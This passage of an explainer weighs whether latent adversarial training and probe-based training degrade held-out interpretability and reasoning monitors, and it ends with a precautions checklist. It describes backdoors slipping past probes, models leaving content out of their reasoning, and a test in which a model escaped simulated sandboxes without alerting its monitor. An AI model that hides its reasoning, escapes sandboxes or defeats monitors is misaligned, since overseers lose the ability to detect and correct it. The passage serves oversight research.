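Developers could also put indirect pressure on probes by using them to choose between models. LAT's results depend heavily on its settings, so a developer may train many versions and keep one that passes an audit. Suppose that out of 100 versions, 60 have lost a backdoor, 30 still have it where a probe can detect it, and 10 have it where the probe can't. Discarding the 30 that the probe flags lowers the share with the backdoor from 40% to 14% (10 of 70). But the probe misses the backdoor in all 10, so running it again on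 the remaining versions would give the developer no further evidence that the backdoor is gone.

The researcher John Wentworth goes further than Mowshowitz. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that he objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. On his view, leaving probes out of the loss would not make LAT more acceptable. His objection would also apply to ordinary refusal training, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer either LAT or refusal training over the other.

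### Keep a separate check

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts some training on imperfect measures if developers keep a test of what the model is really thinking. He adds that they must not train on that test or "anything remotely similar to it".

Joey Yudelson, at the research group Aether, tested how much protection this gives in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (2026). He trained Qwen3-8B on the hardcoding task from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, penalizing it with either a probe or a language model that judged its answers. He then checked the monitors he had kept out of training. His measure, d′, is the gap between a monitor's average scores for cheating and honest answers, in standard deviations.

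Training against a probe reduced d′ for all the language-model monitors. The reduction may have been larger than for a second probe, but the uncertainty was large. Training against a weak language model made the probes worse, while training against a strong one made most other monitors better. In one run, the d′ of a strong held-out monitor fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The monitor still gave cheating answers high suspicion scores, but it had started to give honest answers higher scores too.

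These results come from one model and one task. The probes also read a frozen copy of the original model, so only changes in what the trained model wrote could reduce their accuracy. LAT threatens probes mainly by changing the activations themselves, which this design excludes. Yudelson says he could not have predicted even the direction of these effects. He recommends that developers have evidence or a theoretical argument that a held-out monitor will survive training, rather than just leaving it out of the loss, and this advice applies to LAT too.

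Applying Kokotajlo's condition means judging which audits resemble LAT. Latent attacks and steering do, but brief fine-tuning does not. Probes are harder to classify because they are never part of the loss but may read the layers that the adversary perturbs. Written reasoning is independent of LAT only if the developer's example answers contain no reasoning. If each example refusal includes a few sentences of tidy reasoning, LAT trains the reasoning directly.

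Yudelson also distinguishes two ways monitors can fail together. Training may damage them together, or they may miss the same misbehaviour from the start. The second may have happened with the jailbreaks that got past both a LAT-trained model and its monitors.

### Decide case by case

Neel Nanda, who worked on the study by Wong and colleagues, rejects a general ban. In a post that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length, he points out that all training optimizes some stand-in for the behaviour developers want. By convention, developers train on outputs and avoid training on written reasoning. He sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations, and thinks the answer depends on facts nobody has established. Activations may also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching.

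Nanda expects training to take the easiest route to a lower loss. The monitor therefore has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but a weaker monitor may be enough if good behaviour is nearly as easy. He worries more about probes that developers keep refitting during training, because this rewards the model for being hard to probe at all, whereas a model that defeats one frozen probe may still be readable by a new one. One reader doubted this, arguing that if new linear probes had been able to follow the changes in a model's representations so far, they could probably follow later changes too.

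Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* is close to the strict view on language models, despite its title. He calls the straightforward version of such training "almost definitely a very bad idea", unless interpretability improves so much that no bad thought can escape detection. He defends a different design, modelled on the brain. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs as well as to what people see, because people feel for a friend they believe is suffering far away. Even this design is not foolproof, he says, since some people learn to avoid strong social reactions by controlling what they pay attention to.

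A literature review from Aether gives a reason to prefer training on probes over training on text monitors. Developers can hold out probes fitted on other data or at other layers, and can fit new probes after training. But if a model stops writing down its bad reasoning, no text monitor can recover it.

For reading audits, these considerations mostly favour LAT, which has no probe to freeze or refit and usually trains on good answers that the developer supplies.

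The question about refitting matters more for perturbing audits. LAT's adversary searches for a new perturbation at every step, so it is more like a constantly refitted probe than a frozen one. By Nanda's reasoning, LAT would make a model resistant to latent attacks in general. An auditor can often fix an outdated probe by fitting a new one, but if a perturbing audit stops working on a LAT-trained model, a new search of the same kind may not fix it.

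### The dispute over Goodfire

These disagreements sharpened in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company behind Prasad and colleagues' probe rewards, announced a plan to use interpretability to control what models learn. The announcement accompanied a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on it gets better at arithmetic but starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses sparse autoencoder features to divide the training update into labelled parts, so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate style. Simply deleting the pirate directions fails because the model learns the style in another way. The company says that other algorithms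 avoid this problem.

A commenter in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), an online discussion of the plan, replied that choosing among the parts would help only if the developer could interpret all of them correctly. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the pressure would move into the parts that nobody understands.

Other critics worried more about who would use the method. They expected the leading AI companies to adopt it if it improved their models, and to assume it did no harm until someone proved otherwise. One called this an inverted burden of proof. Without another monitor they knew to be intact, the companies would lose their means of checking whether the training had worked.

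Goodfire accepts that there is a tension here. Its suggested solution, which it describes as hypothetical, is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower tools that take more. These might include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire concedes that tools which share an assumption about how models store concepts are less independent than they look.

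Nanda replied that the damage is an empirical question, and that avoiding the research would leave it unanswered. He also doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a test, since he knew of no lie detector he trusted. If linear probes stopped working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work. He thought the leading companies were unlikely to adopt such training soon because it would complicate their software, but another researcher estimated that the necessary changes would take a few days.

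The critics have the stronger argument about incentives, and Nanda has the stronger argument about the state of the evidence. Both points apply to LAT. A developer can adopt LAT to stop jailbreaks without using any interpretability tool, so nothing would prompt the scrutiny that Goodfire received. The developer might not think to measure whether monitoring got worse, and so would never have to decide whether that loss was acceptable. But a company that had no trustworthy probes before LAT has less monitoring to lose.

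### What developers report

In their published accounts, developers mostly describe using model internals for auditing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to an output. It presents these as practical tools for its alignment assessment.

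Anthropic also studied Claude Mythos Preview with "emotion vectors", which are directions in the activations that correspond to emotions, and with verbalizers, which turn activations into text descriptions. Peiris (2026) notes that the company did not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes that matter most for alignment. She proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model strategically concealed something. This would also help a developer who follows the held-out rule, since running two monitors on the same episodes is the simplest way to find out whether they miss the same things.

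A developer can use a model's internals in both audits and training, and can lose a held-out check by accident. The training discussion in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes a section on the risks of "contamination or 'Goodharting'". *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticizes the company for errors that exposed its models' written reasoning to the training signal. Redwood warns that such accidents can make evaluations radically misleading.

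The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. This norm would not restrict LAT unless the example answers included reasoning. A developer could follow the norm and still change the activations that its probes read.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Activations matter more to auditors if a model's text reveals less, and the UK AI Security Institute has published evidence that this is happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

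One of those properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

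OpenAI found a similar change. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra changed its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases in one test. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, did so in 16.1% and 1.7% of cases. The company said it was looking into other ways to monitor its models, including reading their activations.

The institute also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test used a pre-release version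 of the model with its safeguards off.

None of these tests involved LAT or read activations, so they don't show that internal monitors work any better. But they make it more important that probes work. When a model writes out its plans, a developer can tolerate a damaged probe because the text provides another check. If a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, the probe may be the only monitor that could detect a bad plan before the model acts on it.

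### What a developer using LAT should check

Each of the three views implies some precautions. None of their authors listed precautions for LAT, so the steps below are inferences from their arguments.

1. Before training, fit probes to the model and decide which monitors and audits will stay out of training.
2. Write down the layers, token positions and sizes of perturbation that LAT will use. Don't count a later audit with similar perturbations as independent.
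3. Choose LAT's settings without consulting the held-out monitors. If a monitor does influence the choice, treat it as part of training from then on.
4. After training, compare old and fresh probes on the new model and on a control copy trained without the adversary.
5. Try the whole procedure on a model with a planted flaw.
6. Repeat the checks after any further training, since later updates can also change what the probes read.

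In the third step, it is difficult to decide when to check the monitors. Yudelson found that monitors tended to deteriorate gradually, so checking them a few times during training could catch the problem early. But a developer who adjusts the training after each check is starting to optimize for the monitor. One compromise is to divide the held-out monitors into two groups, check the first at intervals with a stopping rule fixed in advance, and use the second only once, at the end.

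The three views differ most over what to do if that final check raises an alarm. The obvious response is to run LAT again with a larger bound until the alarm stops. Mowshowitz would count this as training on the detector. Kokotajlo's rule could allow it, but the developer would need another, sufficiently different monitor to judge the result. Nanda's approach would call for evidence from models with known flaws on whether repeated runs remove the flaw or only stop the alarm. No one appears to have published such evidence for LAT.
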